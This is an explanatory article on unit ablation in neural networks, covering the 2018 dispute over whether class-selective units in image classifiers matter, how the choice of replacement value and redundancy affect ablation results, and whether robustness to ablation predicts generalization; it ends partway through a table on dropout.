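# Unit ablation in vision networks and the dispute over selective units

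## Units, selective responses and the question ablation was meant to answer

Unit ablation is a way of finding out what the parts of an artificial neural network do. A researcher fixes the output of one internal component (a *unit*) of a trained network at a constant value, usually zero, and measures how much worse the network performs. The technique comes from neuroscience, where, according to *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018), researchers have removed brain tissue to learn its function for over two hundred years. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) credits the AI pioneer Allen Newell with later bringing the term *ablation* into the study of technical systems.

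In 2018 unit ablation led to a dispute about image-recognition networks. Some units in these networks respond strongly to one kind of thing, such as cats or beds, and weakly to everything else. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018) that such units mattered no more to a network's overall accuracy than units with no clear preference. That June, Zhou, Sun and colleagues at MIT and Harvard replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) that removing a single unit could badly damage the recognition of particular classes.

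### A small image classifier

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, used a small network that sorts 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits into ten classes, one for each digit. Its units are grouped into layers that work one after another. The input layer holds the 784 pixel values. The next layers are a hidden layer of 20 units, a second hidden layer of 10, and an output layer of 10, with one unit for each class.

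Each unit in the first hidden layer has 784 weights, one per pixel. It multiplies each pixel value by the matching weight, adds up the products, and outputs the sum if it is positive or zero otherwise. This output is the unit's activation for that image, written *a_j* = max(0, Σ *w_ji x_i*) for unit *j*, where the *x_i* are the pixel values and the *w_ji* are the unit's weights. The second hidden layer does the same with the 20 activations of the first. The ten output units then take weighted sums of the second layer's activations, which are the class scores. The softmax function turns these scores into ten positive numbers that add up to 1, and the network's answer is the digit with the highest number. The network has 15,980 weights in total.

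Training starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors on labelled examples. Meyes and colleagues trained their network on 60,000 images, going through the full set 100 times. It then correctly classified 94.64% of 10,000 images that were not used in training, a measure called test accuracy. Training accuracy is the same measure on the training images, and generalization is the ability to do well on images outside the training set.

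A network can do well on its training images and still fail on new ones. Morcos and colleagues, following a 2017 paper by Zhang and others, shuffled some or all of the labels in their training sets, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 8. Their networks still reached a training accuracy close to 100%. But when all the labels are shuffled, no pattern links images to labels, so a network can fit them only by storing the examples one by one, and it does no better than chance on new images. Networks trained on partly or wholly shuffled labels are called memorizing networks.

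Most image classifiers are convolutional, which changes what a unit looks like. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights called a filter slides across the picture and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The result is a grid of activations, called a feature map or channel, with high values wherever the local pattern fits the filter. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) used a version of AlexNet, the eight-layer network that demonstrated the potential of this design. In that version, the first convolutional layer produces 96 feature maps of 55 by 55 activations, and the fifth produces 256 maps of 13 by 13. After those come fully connected layers like the ones in the digit network, with 4,096 units that each output one number.

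Morcos and colleagues count a whole feature map as one unit, as do the other ablation papers on convolutional networks. Removing one unit therefore silences one activation in a fully connected layer, but 169 in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer and 3,025 in its first.

Two training techniques, batch normalization and dropout, come up repeatedly in the dispute. Batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in 2015, rescales each unit's activations during training to have the same mean and spread over every small batch of images, then applies a scale and offset learned for that unit. It usually makes training faster and more stable. Dropout, from a 2014 paper by Srivastava and others, sets a random fraction of the units to zero at each training step. This amounts to ablation during training, and it favours weights that still work when some units are missing.

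A generative adversarial network, or GAN, makes images instead of classifying them. Its generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and its discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones. Training pushes the generator towards images that the discriminator cannot tell apart from photographs. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examined a generator that turns 512 random numbers into a picture of a kitchen through 15 convolutional layers. Its units act before the image exists, so a unit that is active where a lamp will appear must be helping to draw the lamp rather than detecting it.

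### From cat neurons to object detectors

The idea that one unit might represent one thing is older than these networks. In 1959 Hubel and Wiesel described cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges at a particular place. Researchers later found cells tuned to individual objects more or less regardless of how the object looked, as Barrett, Morcos and Macke recount in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018). Neuroscientists half-jokingly call such cells "grandmother neurons".

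Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, tested whether an artificial network could acquire such a neuron without labels. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and spent three days on 1,000 machines training a network with a billion connections to reconstruct the frames from its own activations. They then tested every neuron as a face detector on 37,000 images, of which 13,026 showed faces. An image was classified as a face if the neuron's activation passed a threshold, and for each neuron they kept the best of 20 thresholds. The best neuron classified 81.7% of the images correctly, compared with 64.8% for answering "no face" every time. By the same procedure they found a neuron for human bodies (76.7%) and one for cat faces (74.8%).

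These are weaker detectors than the phrase "cat neuron" suggests. The cat neuron beat constant guessing by ten percentage points. Because Le and colleagues chose the neuron and its threshold using the same images they scored it on, a fairer comparison is with the best result of another search. In their own comparison, the best of 100,000 image patches, used as simple templates, reached 74% on faces and between 67% and 68% on cats, about seven points below the neurons. Learning from faces clearly contributed too, because the best neuron's score on faces fell to 72.5% when the researchers removed frames with detectable faces from the training set.

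Zhou and colleagues (2014) found more, in a setting where the result was harder to explain away. They trained an AlexNet-type network on 2.4 million photographs labelled only by scene, with 205 categories such as bedroom, art gallery and bookstore, and compared it with a network of the same design trained on photographs of objects. To learn what the units responded to, they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each unit, a worker saw the 60 images that activated it most strongly, cropped to the region responsible, named their common theme, and marked the images that did not fit. In each layer, around 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their images.

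The scene network had no object labels, yet in its last convolutional stage 15 units detected buildings, 9 detected people and 6 detected lamps, with each lamp unit preferring a different type of lamp. The objects that had units were mostly those that help to tell scenes apart. Across object classes, the number of units correlated at 0.84 with how often the object was the best clue to a scene, and at 0.54 with how common the object was. However, 115 of the 256 units at this stage detected no object. Zhou and colleagues left open whether the network had learned incompletely or was also using textures and parts. The workers looked only at the images that activated each unit most strongly, so their labels don't show how it responds to other images.

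Other groups meanwhile visualized what units respond to by computing images that activate a given unit as strongly as possible. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) describe detectors for buttons, patches of cloth and buildings found this way. They also point out a question these images left unanswered: "how do these neurons actually connect to what the network does in practice?"

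### Why a response is not yet a use

In a network that recognizes bedrooms, a unit can respond perfectly to beds and still have little or no effect on the "bedroom" score. This is possible because the unit's response depends on its inputs, while its effect depends on how later layers process its output. The weights leading out of the unit may be close to zero. They may also be large, but if several other units respond to beds, losing one changes the total very little. Later layers may also cancel the unit's contribution. Conversely, a unit that responds to a jumble of unrelated pictures may still carry information that later layers depend on.

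Zhou and colleagues cut bedroom photographs down piece by piece, each time removing the segment that least lowered the score for the correct category, until their scene network no longer recognized the scene. The bed was among the last things left in 87% of cases. This is good evidence that the classification depended on the bed, but because the experiment altered the pictures and left the network intact, it doesn't show which units carried the information.

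In neuroscience too, activity that rises and falls with a behaviour suggests that a brain region takes part in it, but confirming that the region is a cause requires interfering with it and seeing whether the behaviour suffers (Bell and Bultitude, 2018, *Methods matter*). Jean Pierre Flourens was removing parts of animals' brains in the 1820s, and physicians such as Paul Broca inferred the functions of regions from patients with damage to them. Later, the famous patient H.M. lost most of his hippocampus to surgery and with it the ability to form new memories. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* uses his case to illustrate how a lost ability points to the function of the lost tissue. The inference is firmer when there is a double dissociation, in which a lesion in one place impairs function A and spares B, while a lesion elsewhere impairs B and spares A.

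Interfering with neurons sometimes gives results that contradict what recordings had suggested. Silencing neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of the parietal lobe, had no effect on decisions in motion tasks, according to studies cited in *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions*. Yet these neurons track the accumulating evidence while an animal judges which way a pattern of dots is moving, which suggests that the judgement happens there. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation* calls the results of such interventions mixed, and finds deficits for which the brain then compensates. An animal that performs normally after a lesion may therefore never have needed the region, or its brain may have compensated for the damage.

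Artificial networks remove many of the difficulties of lesion work. Researchers can't choose where strokes and injuries occur, as Bell and Bultitude point out, and patients are often tested weeks or years later, after the brain has had time to reorganize. Silencing a single neuron is technically hard even in animals. In a trained network, a researcher can silence exactly one unit, run the same thousands of test images before and after, then restore the unit and go on to the next. The network doesn't reorganize between tests unless someone retrains it. Redundancy is still a problem, however, because other units may already have carried the same information.

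### What hung on the answer

By 2018, researchers had found many units with recognizable preferences and had a tool for testing whether those preferences mattered. Morcos and colleagues reviewed the earlier work on selective units and noted that none of it had tested whether a unit's selectivity was related to its importance to the network. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a post for general readers, Morcos and Barrett (2018) asked whether the neurons that are easier to interpret are also more important to the network's computation.

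There was some reason to doubt it. According to Barrett and colleagues, neuroscientists had concentrated on clearly tuned neurons partly because of the limits of their recording equipment. Later studies found that such neurons were fairly uncommon and that neurons with ambiguous tuning held much of the information about a task. Researchers studying artificial networks could have made a similar selection, since a neuron that responds to cats makes a better illustration than one that responds to a burger, a giraffe and a plane.

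Olah and Satyanarayan hoped to explain a network's decisions by following them through named units, such as a floppy-ear detector that fires and raises the probability of "Labrador retriever". A catalogue of units and what they respond to is a good start on such an explanation if the network relies mostly on units like that one. But if they matter no more than other units, the catalogue covers only the parts that happen to be easy to describe and may miss most of the computation. Morcos and colleagues therefore warned that methods which analyse highly selective units, or search for the image that excites a unit most, "may be misleading". Bau and colleagues later raised the same problem about a unit that activates on trees, whose response could be "a spurious correlation" or could have a causal role in how the network deals with trees.

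A network with 365 classes can lose almost all its accuracy on one class while its average accuracy barely changes. Two experimenters can therefore remove the same unit and get opposite impressions of whether it matters, if one measures average accuracy and the other measures accuracy on each class.

The main papers appeared in this order:

- **2017:** Bau, Zhou, Khosla, Oliva and Torralba publish *Network Dissection*, which replaces the hired workers with an automatic comparison between units and labelled visual concepts.
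- **March 2018:** Morcos and Barrett present the DeepMind ablation experiments to general readers, shortly before the paper by Morcos and colleagues appears at the International Conference on Learning Representations.
- **June 2018:** Zhou and colleagues (2018) publish their reply, with ablations in networks for objects and for scenes.
- **November 2018:** Barrett, Morcos and Macke review the question alongside the neuroscience.
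- **January 2019:** Meyes and colleagues publish their ablations of the small digit network and of a much larger classifier.
- **September 2020:** Bau and colleagues bring classifiers and image generators together in one study, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

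## What removing a unit measures, and what it can miss

An experimenter ablates a unit by fixing its activation at a constant *c* and computing the later layers from that value. Morcos and colleagues describe the aim as making the unit's value independent of the input, so that later layers receive the same number from it whether the picture shows a cat or a truck.

This definition does not specify which constant to use or how many units to remove together. Either choice can turn a large effect into a small one.

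### Ways of removing a unit

The usual constant is zero. Zhou and colleagues set the unit's incoming weights to zero, along with its bias, a learned number that many networks add to the weighted sum. Meyes and colleagues also zeroed the incoming weights in their digit network, which has no biases. The weighted sum is then zero for every image, which in a simple layer has the same effect as clamping the activation to zero. If batch normalization comes between the sum and the activation, the activation is still constant but may not be zero, because normalization subtracts a stored mean and adds a learned offset.

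The main alternative to setting a unit to zero is to clamp it to its mean activation over a set of images. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, point out that clamping a unit to any constant is equivalent to deleting it and adjusting the biases in the next layer. If unit *j* feeds unit *k* through the weight *w_jk*, then clamping *j* at *c* adds *w_jk c* to the input of *k* for every image. If *c* = 0, the biases don't change. If *c* is the mean, each unit in the next layer keeps its average input and loses only the variation that *j* contributed. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of language models, likewise describes zero ablation as removing both a component's mean and its variation, and mean ablation as removing only the variation.

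Zero ablation therefore measures how well the network works when the unit outputs zero, while mean ablation measures how much the network relies on differences in the unit's activation between images. A unit that outputs 5 for every image carries no information about them, and mean ablation correctly shows no effect. Zero ablation may still do great damage, because the later layers were trained with that 5 always present.

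Zhou and colleagues also removed directions that don't coincide with a unit. They applied a random rotation to a layer's activation vector **a**, so that each new coordinate was a mixture of all the units, and then set one coordinate to zero. In terms of the original units, this replaces **a** with **a** − (**r**·**a**)**r**, where **r** is the removed direction, scaled to length 1. This is ordinary zero ablation when **r** points along a single unit, whereas a random **r** changes every unit a little. The comparison tests whether the damage from removing a unit is specific to units or would follow from removing any direction.

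### Zero against the mean

Morcos and colleagues compared the two constants in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They removed more and more feature maps, clamping them either to zero or to their mean, calculated separately for each position in the map. Clamping to the mean did significantly more damage, so they used zero in all their other experiments. They also noted that researchers who prune networks, removing units to make the networks smaller and faster, generally use zero.

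Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce this result in general. They trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, and found that whether zero or the mean was the better constant depended on the activation function, the training method and the order in which they removed units. On digits and clothing, networks with the max(0, ·) activation trained with dropout performed better when removed units were set to zero, with a large difference in the second hidden layer. In networks trained with a penalty on large weights instead, the mean sometimes did less damage, mostly in the first layer, where the difference was small.

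Training probably explains part of this pattern. Dropout trains a network's later layers with some units set to zero. A unit with the max(0, ·) activation also outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative, so later layers receive zeros during training even without dropout. An averaged feature map, by contrast, is a faint blur that perhaps no single image would produce.

### Values that later layers never met

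Clamping a unit to a value it rarely takes may make performance collapse because the value is unusual, not because the network needed the unit. Morcos and colleagues raised this problem when they compared constants. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of harm. *Deletion* is the loss of the information the component would have carried about the input. *Spoofing* is the harm done by the replacement value, which can make the network treat one input as another or produce a combination of activations that no training input ever produced.

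Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs that depends entirely on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information is removed and the network makes the best prediction possible without it, each answer gets a probability of 0.5, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's value for the other input, the network gives the wrong answer a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite. The second loss is larger because the inserted value adds false information as well as removing the correct information.

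Setting a unit to zero can also give later layers false information. For example, if a unit is active only when a picture contains a bed, setting it to zero for a picture of a bedroom gives later layers the value they would normally receive from a room without a bed, while other units still respond to the pillows and the lamp. If the network's answer changes, the network does use the unit, but the size of the change reflects both the loss of the bed signal and the effect of a false "no bed" signal.

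Li and Janson's remedy is to choose the constant that does the least harm. Write *M*(*x*) for the network's normal output on input *x*, and *M*(*x*, *a*) for its output when the component has the value *a*. Optimal ablation uses

*a\** = the value of *a* that minimizes the average of *L*(*M*(*X*, *a*), *M*(*X*)),

where *L* measures how far the altered output is from the normal one and *X* ranges over the test inputs. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average. The proof is short: if the replacement is random, its expected damage is an average over the constants it might take, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. Any extra damage under zero or the mean must therefore be spoofing, because the optimal constant conveys no more about the input than they do.

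Li and Janson measured the difference in GPT-2-small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation, and 17.7% of that under *resample ablation*, which inserts the component's value from a randomly chosen other input. So in this test, most of the damage measured by the older methods did not come from losing information. These percentages can't be assumed to hold for the vision experiments, because the components were attention heads and whole blocks, which are much larger than a unit in an image classifier, and because the loss has no upper limit, so a few confident errors can dominate it.

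To find *a\**, *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that trace computations inside language models, starts from the mean and adjusts the constant by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. The mean is already the best choice when the output depends linearly on the component and the loss is squared error. Li and Janson warn that the mean can be arbitrarily bad when the later computation is strongly nonlinear. Even the optimal constant may give the later layers false information if every value the component can take carries information they use.

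Researchers still disagree about which replacement value to use. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used zero for its main experiments on language models but repeated them with the mean, because there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested the reverse of ordinary ablation, keeping a small set of components in a language model and replacing all the others. The model kept its original prediction in 33% of cases with zero, 5% with the mean and 3% with a resampled value. Zero did best partly because it also removed components that had been suppressing the prediction.

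Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these choices on a common scale. They use pairs of true and false statements and study a language model neuron whose activation differs between the two statements in a pair. Let *m* be the midpoint of the two activations, and let Δ be the activation on the opposite statement minus the normal one. Clamping the neuron at *v* is then a dose of λ = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at 0 it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at −1 it has its value for the opposite statement. Zero and the mean fall at different points on this scale for different inputs, so clamping two neurons to zero doesn't disturb them equally.

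In an image classifier, a unit that is active only on beds already outputs zero for most pictures, so clamping it to zero changes nothing there. Clamping a unit that is active on every picture changes its output on all of them. Removing the bed unit can therefore cause errors on far fewer pictures, which limits how far average accuracy can fall, however much the network relies on that unit for beds.

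Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, devised a control for damage that any disturbance would cause. They replaced the output of one block of an image classifier with its mean, then compared this with a change of the same size at the same place, shuffled across the channels so that it no longer related to what the block computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, the shuffled changes did almost the same damage, with a difference between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points when averaged over the blocks. Removing a block from this model does only about 0.34 points of damage on average, which leaves little room for a difference. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, real ablations did up to 4.2 points more damage than shuffled ones, so the test can detect lost content when there is some. The 2018 ablation experiments had no such control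 for single units, although the random rotations of Zhou and colleagues served a related purpose.

### Redundancy and joint removal

Even with an ideal replacement value, ablating one unit can miss its contribution if another unit does the same work. Suppose two duplicate units each add 1 to the score for "bedroom" whenever the picture shows a bedroom, and nothing otherwise. The only rival class always scores 0.9. For a picture of a bedroom, zero ablation then gives:

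| Units removed | Bedroom score | Rival score | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 0.9 | Bedroom |
| First only | 1 | 0.9 | Bedroom |
| Second only | 1 | 0.9 | Bedroom |
| Both | 0 | 0.9 | Rival |

Removing either unit alone changes no answers, so each has an accuracy drop of zero. Removing both makes the network misclassify every bedroom picture, even though the two separate drops add up to zero.

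Part of the problem is that accuracy records only which score is higher. Removing one unit lowers the bedroom score from 2 to 1 and the softmax probability of "bedroom" from 75% to 52%. But a finer measure doesn't always help. If a later layer caps the combined signal at 1, one unit is enough to reach the cap, so removing the other changes neither the answer nor the score.

The replacement value also matters here. If half of the test pictures are bedrooms, each unit's mean is 0.5. Clamping both units to the mean gives every picture a bedroom score of 1, which is higher than 0.9. The network then classifies every bedroom correctly and every rival picture incorrectly, the reverse of what happens under zero ablation. Overall accuracy is 50% in both cases.

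Cumulative ablation, which removes more and more units together, can expose redundancy of this kind. Amjad and colleagues preferred it because most networks in use have far more units than they need, so removing one often has a negligible effect whatever its properties. Morcos and colleagues used it to plot accuracy against the number of units removed. But the damage after fifty removals results from losing the whole set, so it can't be attributed to the last unit removed. The order of removal also matters, and no one can test every set, because a layer of 256 units has about 10^77 subsets. Experimenters therefore remove units in several random orders or rank them first by some property.

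### Redundancy in trained networks

Meyes and colleagues looked for redundancy in their digit network by removing units from the first hidden layer, first singly and then in pairs. The effect of removing a single unit varied greatly among the 20 units. Removing unit 12 lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing unit 6 lowered it by 1.4, and three others had similarly small effects. These four units had also changed little from their random starting weights during training, which suggests that their removal had little effect because they had learned little, and not just because other units could compensate. Removing unit 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but improved recognition of the digit 5 by 5.7 points.

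Removing some pairs of units did more damage than the sum of their single effects. In one case, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes when both units were missing, although it had classified those same images correctly with either one missing. Meyes and colleagues took this to mean that the two units represented the same features. The result shows that either unit was enough for the network to classify those images correctly, but the two may have represented different features. If one of the bedroom units responded to mattresses and the other to headboards, the table above would be the same for any picture that showed both.

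The combined damage from removing several units can also exceed the sum of their separate effects simply because the removals disturb the network. Kousar and Zia found that removing all the blocks of one type from a MambaVision model did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each block alone. Shuffled changes of the same size compounded much less, which suggests that the blocks share content. For pairs of neighbouring blocks, however, shuffled changes that preserved the alignment between the two disturbances reproduced most of the excess. Meyes and colleagues had no such control for their pairs.

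Meyes and colleagues also removed groups of similar filters from VGG-19, a much larger classifier trained on the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet. Because the filters in a group had similar weights, this method was more likely than random choice to remove duplicates together. Two of the later convolutional layers were much more sensitive than the others, while in another deep layer, raising the share of removed filters from 10% to 25% did almost no further damage. They suggest that other filters, in the same layer or elsewhere, also represent what the removed filters did.

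They then retrained damaged copies of the network, keeping the layers before the damage fixed. After they removed a quarter of the filters in either of the two sensitive layers, one pass through the training images brought the network back to within one point of its original top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest-scoring classes). Even with about 80% of a layer's filters gone, retraining brought it to within four points. So a filter can be necessary to the current network but replaceable after further training.

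*Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) examines how spare units multiply as networks become wider (with more units per layer). It distinguishes *prunable* units, whose removal changes the network's answers little, from *redundant* units, whose activations are linear combinations of those of other units in the same layer. A unit can have either property without the other. One with a unique signal but outgoing weights of zero is prunable but not redundant. Two units with the same activation *u* are redundant, but removing either may do great damage. Suppose the next layer gives the first a weight of 5 and the second a weight of −4, so that together they contribute *u*. Removing the first leaves −4*u*, and removing the second leaves 5*u*. Great damage from an ablation therefore doesn't prove that the unit carried information found nowhere else.

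To measure prunability, Casper and colleagues removed random sets of units and estimated how many they could remove before 20% of the network's answers changed. For this test they counted each position in a feature map as a separate unit, so their figures don't translate directly into numbers of removable feature maps. To measure redundancy, they counted how many independent patterns it took to account for 95% of the variance in a layer's activations, and treated the remaining units as redundant.

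They applied both measures to several kinds of network, at one-quarter to four times the standard width. Wider networks were at least as accurate as narrow ones, and in all but two comparisons, doubling the width more than doubled the number of spare units. The exceptions were redundant units in Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, and prunable units in a network trained on random labels. The number of units that were not spare also grew with width, though more slowly. Which kind of spare unit developed depended partly on chance features of training. In one network design, changing only the spread of the random starting weights produced more of one kind and fewer of the other.

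### What follows when removal changes nothing

If removing a unit leaves accuracy unchanged, the network can do without that unit on these images, by this measure, as long as all the other units stay in place. That is enough to justify pruning the unit, but it doesn't show that the network makes no use of it. In the bedroom example, each unit supplies half of the winning score for every bedroom picture, yet ablating it has no effect on accuracy. And even if each of twenty units is dispensable by itself, removing all twenty may destroy the network's performance.

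Later components can also hide a unit's effect. Ahmad and colleagues found neurons in language models that normally work against the answer favoured by an earlier neuron. When the experimenters weakened the earlier neuron's signal, this opposition weakened in proportion, so support for the answer fell less than it otherwise would have. This requires no change in the weights and no component to switch on. Of the 81 later components they tested, 52 behaved this way, but they had chosen these components for their connection to words about truth and falsity, so the proportion is little evidence about neurons in general.

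Showing that a unit is unused requires stronger evidence. If all its outgoing weights are zero, it can't affect anything. Otherwise, the experimenter can remove a possible backup first and then test the unit again. In the bedroom example, removing the first unit has a large effect once the second is gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this approach to find backup components in GPT-2-small. It compares a component's effect in the intact model with its effect after another component has been removed. The ranking stayed stable whether the replacement was zero, the mean, a resampled value or random noise.

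The same caution applies to comparisons between groups of units. If removing selective units and removing unselective units both barely change accuracy, the network may use neither group, or it may use both and have backups for both. It may also rely on one group much more than the other, a difference that single ablations can't reveal.

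## Whether networks that generalize rely less on single directions

Morcos and colleagues also used ablation to compare whole networks. They asked whether they could predict how well a network will classify new images from how its performance falls as units are removed. They concluded, in Morcos and Barrett's words, that networks "which generalise better are harder to break".

### Reliance as the area under a curve

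To measure a network's reliance on single directions, Morcos and colleagues plot its accuracy under cumulative ablation, removing the units in random order. The curve starts at the accuracy of the intact network and ends at chance level, which is 10% for ten equally common classes. The faster the curve falls, the more the network relies on single directions. The area under the curve reduces this to one number:

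*A* = ∫₀¹ acc(*f*) d*f*,

where *f* is the fraction of units removed and acc(*f*) is the accuracy that remains. If accuracy stays at 100% until 60% of the units are gone and then drops straight to 10%, the area is 0.64. If the drop comes at 20%, the area is 0.28. A small area means heavy reliance.

The name "reliance on single directions" can mislead, because the area under the ablation curve mostly reflects how many units a network can't lose without failing. Suppose one network of 100 units fails only if it loses one particular unit, while another of the same size fails if it loses any of 20 units. After five random removals, the first still works 95% of the time and the second only 32%. The second therefore counts as more reliant on single directions, although the first also depends completely on a single unit.

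### Why memorizing might take more directions

Morcos and colleagues had what they called a "rough intuition" for expecting a link with generalization. Suppose one network has memorized the label of every training image, while another has learned the pattern that connects images to labels. The shortest complete description of the memorizing network is longer, because it has to include all those labels. That network should therefore use more of its capacity, and so more directions, which makes a disturbance along a random direction more likely to affect one it relies on.

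This argument assumes that memorizing takes up a non-negligible share of the network's capacity, as they acknowledge in a footnote. The assumption isn't obviously true of large networks. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so a list of completely random labels takes about 50,000 × log₂ 10, or 166,000 bits. The convolutional network they trained on these images has about 7.8 million weights. In principle, the labels could fit into a small part of the network, and most random ablations would miss that part.

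The argument also does not account for redundancy. A memorizing network with spare capacity could store several copies of the same information, and it could then keep working after many directions were removed, even though it uses more of them. Experiments have to determine whether trained networks behave as the argument predicts.

### Shuffled labels and added noise

The first experiments compared memorizing networks, trained on shuffled labels, with networks trained on true labels. Morcos and colleagues used three kinds of network:

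- For the MNIST handwritten digits, a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 512 units. They removed units from all layers.
- For CIFAR-10, an 11-layer convolutional network. They removed feature maps from the last three layers only.
- For ImageNet, a 50-layer residual network, a design in which connections skip over some of the layers. Here too they removed feature maps from the last three layers only, and they scored the network on top-5 accuracy.

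They repeated each ablation with ten random orders of removal and scored the networks on their training images, since memorizing networks can't be expected to do well on new images. On all three datasets, memorizing networks lost accuracy significantly faster than networks trained on true labels. But the curves weren't always ordered by the fraction of shuffled labels, so the area under a curve is at best a rough measure of how much a network has memorized.

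Restricting the ablations to late layers probably made the difference easier to see. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) compared five CIFAR-10 networks trained on true labels with five trained on one fixed random labelling. In the early layers, the networks in each group were as similar to one another as those in the other group, perhaps because all of them need edge detectors. In the later layers, the networks trained on true labels resembled one another much more than those trained on random labels did.

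Removing units tests only directions aligned with individual units. To test others, Morcos and colleagues added Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero) to every unit at once, scaled to how much each unit's activation normally varies. Independent noise in every unit moves the layer's activations in a random direction, which almost never coincides with a single unit. As they increased the noise on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the memorizing networks again lost accuracy sooner, so their fragility is not limited to the directions of individual units. But because the noise disturbs all the units together, this experiment measures general sensitivity to disturbance and can't show that a network depends on any one direction.

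### Two hundred networks trained on true labels

Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on the true CIFAR-10 labels to find out whether reliance on single directions also varies among networks that are not forced to memorize. The networks differed in their random starting weights, the order in which they received the images, and their learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. The researchers varied the learning rate to get networks that generalized to different degrees.

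The five networks that generalized best withstood ablation better than the five that generalized worst. Across all 200 networks, a larger area under the ablation curve was associated with a smaller generalization error. The points fell into separate clusters rather than a smooth trend, with what looked like a sudden jump in reliance on single directions between clusters. Morcos and colleagues suggested that the training procedure might produce only a few kinds of solution.

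A few months later, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio compared the eighth layers of the 200 networks using canonical correlation analysis, which finds weighted sums of one network's units that rise and fall with weighted sums of another's. The networks formed five groups, which matched the clusters from the ablation experiment almost perfectly and also corresponded to the networks' learning rates.

This weakens the original result considerably. The learning rate may have affected generalization and robustness to ablation separately, which would make them correlated across the 200 networks even if neither influenced the other. Comparing the best five networks with the worst five doesn't rule this out, since the two sets probably had different learning rates.

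Morcos and colleagues had some evidence against this explanation. Within clusters, too, networks with larger areas tended to have smaller generalization errors. If a cluster contains networks with the same learning rate, this correlation must come from differences in starting weights or data order. They gave one cluster as an example but did not report how strong the correlation was, so it is hard to say how much of the overall relationship would remain with the learning rate held fixed.

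### Choosing a network without a test set

A correlation could be useful even without a causal link, because the area can be computed from training images alone. It might therefore replace the held-out images that researchers normally use to decide when to stop training or which settings to choose. Morcos and colleagues tried it for both purposes.

To study early stopping, they tracked a digit network through training. The area began to shrink when the loss on test images stopped following the loss on training images, which usually means that a network has begun to overfit. They also reported a Spearman correlation of −0.728 between the area and the test loss during training. (This coefficient compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1.) The paper's text attributes this correlation to the digit network, but the graph's caption attributes it to a CIFAR-10 network.

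For choosing settings, they trained 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of images per training step). The area and the test accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.914. The researchers then repeatedly drew 48 of the 96 combinations at random and chose the one with the largest area:

| The chosen setting was among | Choice by area | Choice at random |
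|---|---|---|
| the best 1 of 48 | 13% | 2% |
| the best 5 of 48 | 83% | 10% |
| the best 10 of 48 | 98% | 21% |

Choosing a setting by this area rarely found the best one but almost always avoided a bad one. On average, the chosen setting was one percentage point less accurate on test images than the best available.

Part of this success may simply reflect differences in how well the networks fit their training images. The CIFAR-10 networks all trained for 100 passes through the data, whether or not they had finished learning. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) found in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* that after a fixed amount of training, some networks fit their training images more closely than others, and training loss alone can then predict generalization very well. A poorly chosen learning rate can leave a network with low accuracy on both training and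 test images. Its ablation curve would then start lower and have less area under it, unless the researchers corrected for the starting point.

A related pattern appears in *grokking*, where a network's test accuracy rises long after its training accuracy. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) plots accuracy against the fraction of units randomly silenced as a network moves from memorizing to generalizing. The network became less sensitive to random disturbance as training went on, which agrees with the early-stopping result. But the share of inactive neurons fell as the network began to generalize. One might have expected that share to rise, given the assumption in the description-length argument that generalizing takes fewer directions.

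### Dropout and batch normalization

Dropout seems likely to reduce a network's reliance on single directions because it silences random units during training, but Morcos and colleagues argued that it should protect against ablation only up to about the fraction of units it silences. A memorizing network can withstand dropout by copying the information in one unit to several others, and training doesn't encourage more copies than that requires.

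The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a network keeps each piece of information in three units, any one of which is enough. If each unit is silenced independently with probability *p*, all three are lost with probability *p*³:

| Fraction of units silenced | Chance of losing all three copies |
|---|---|
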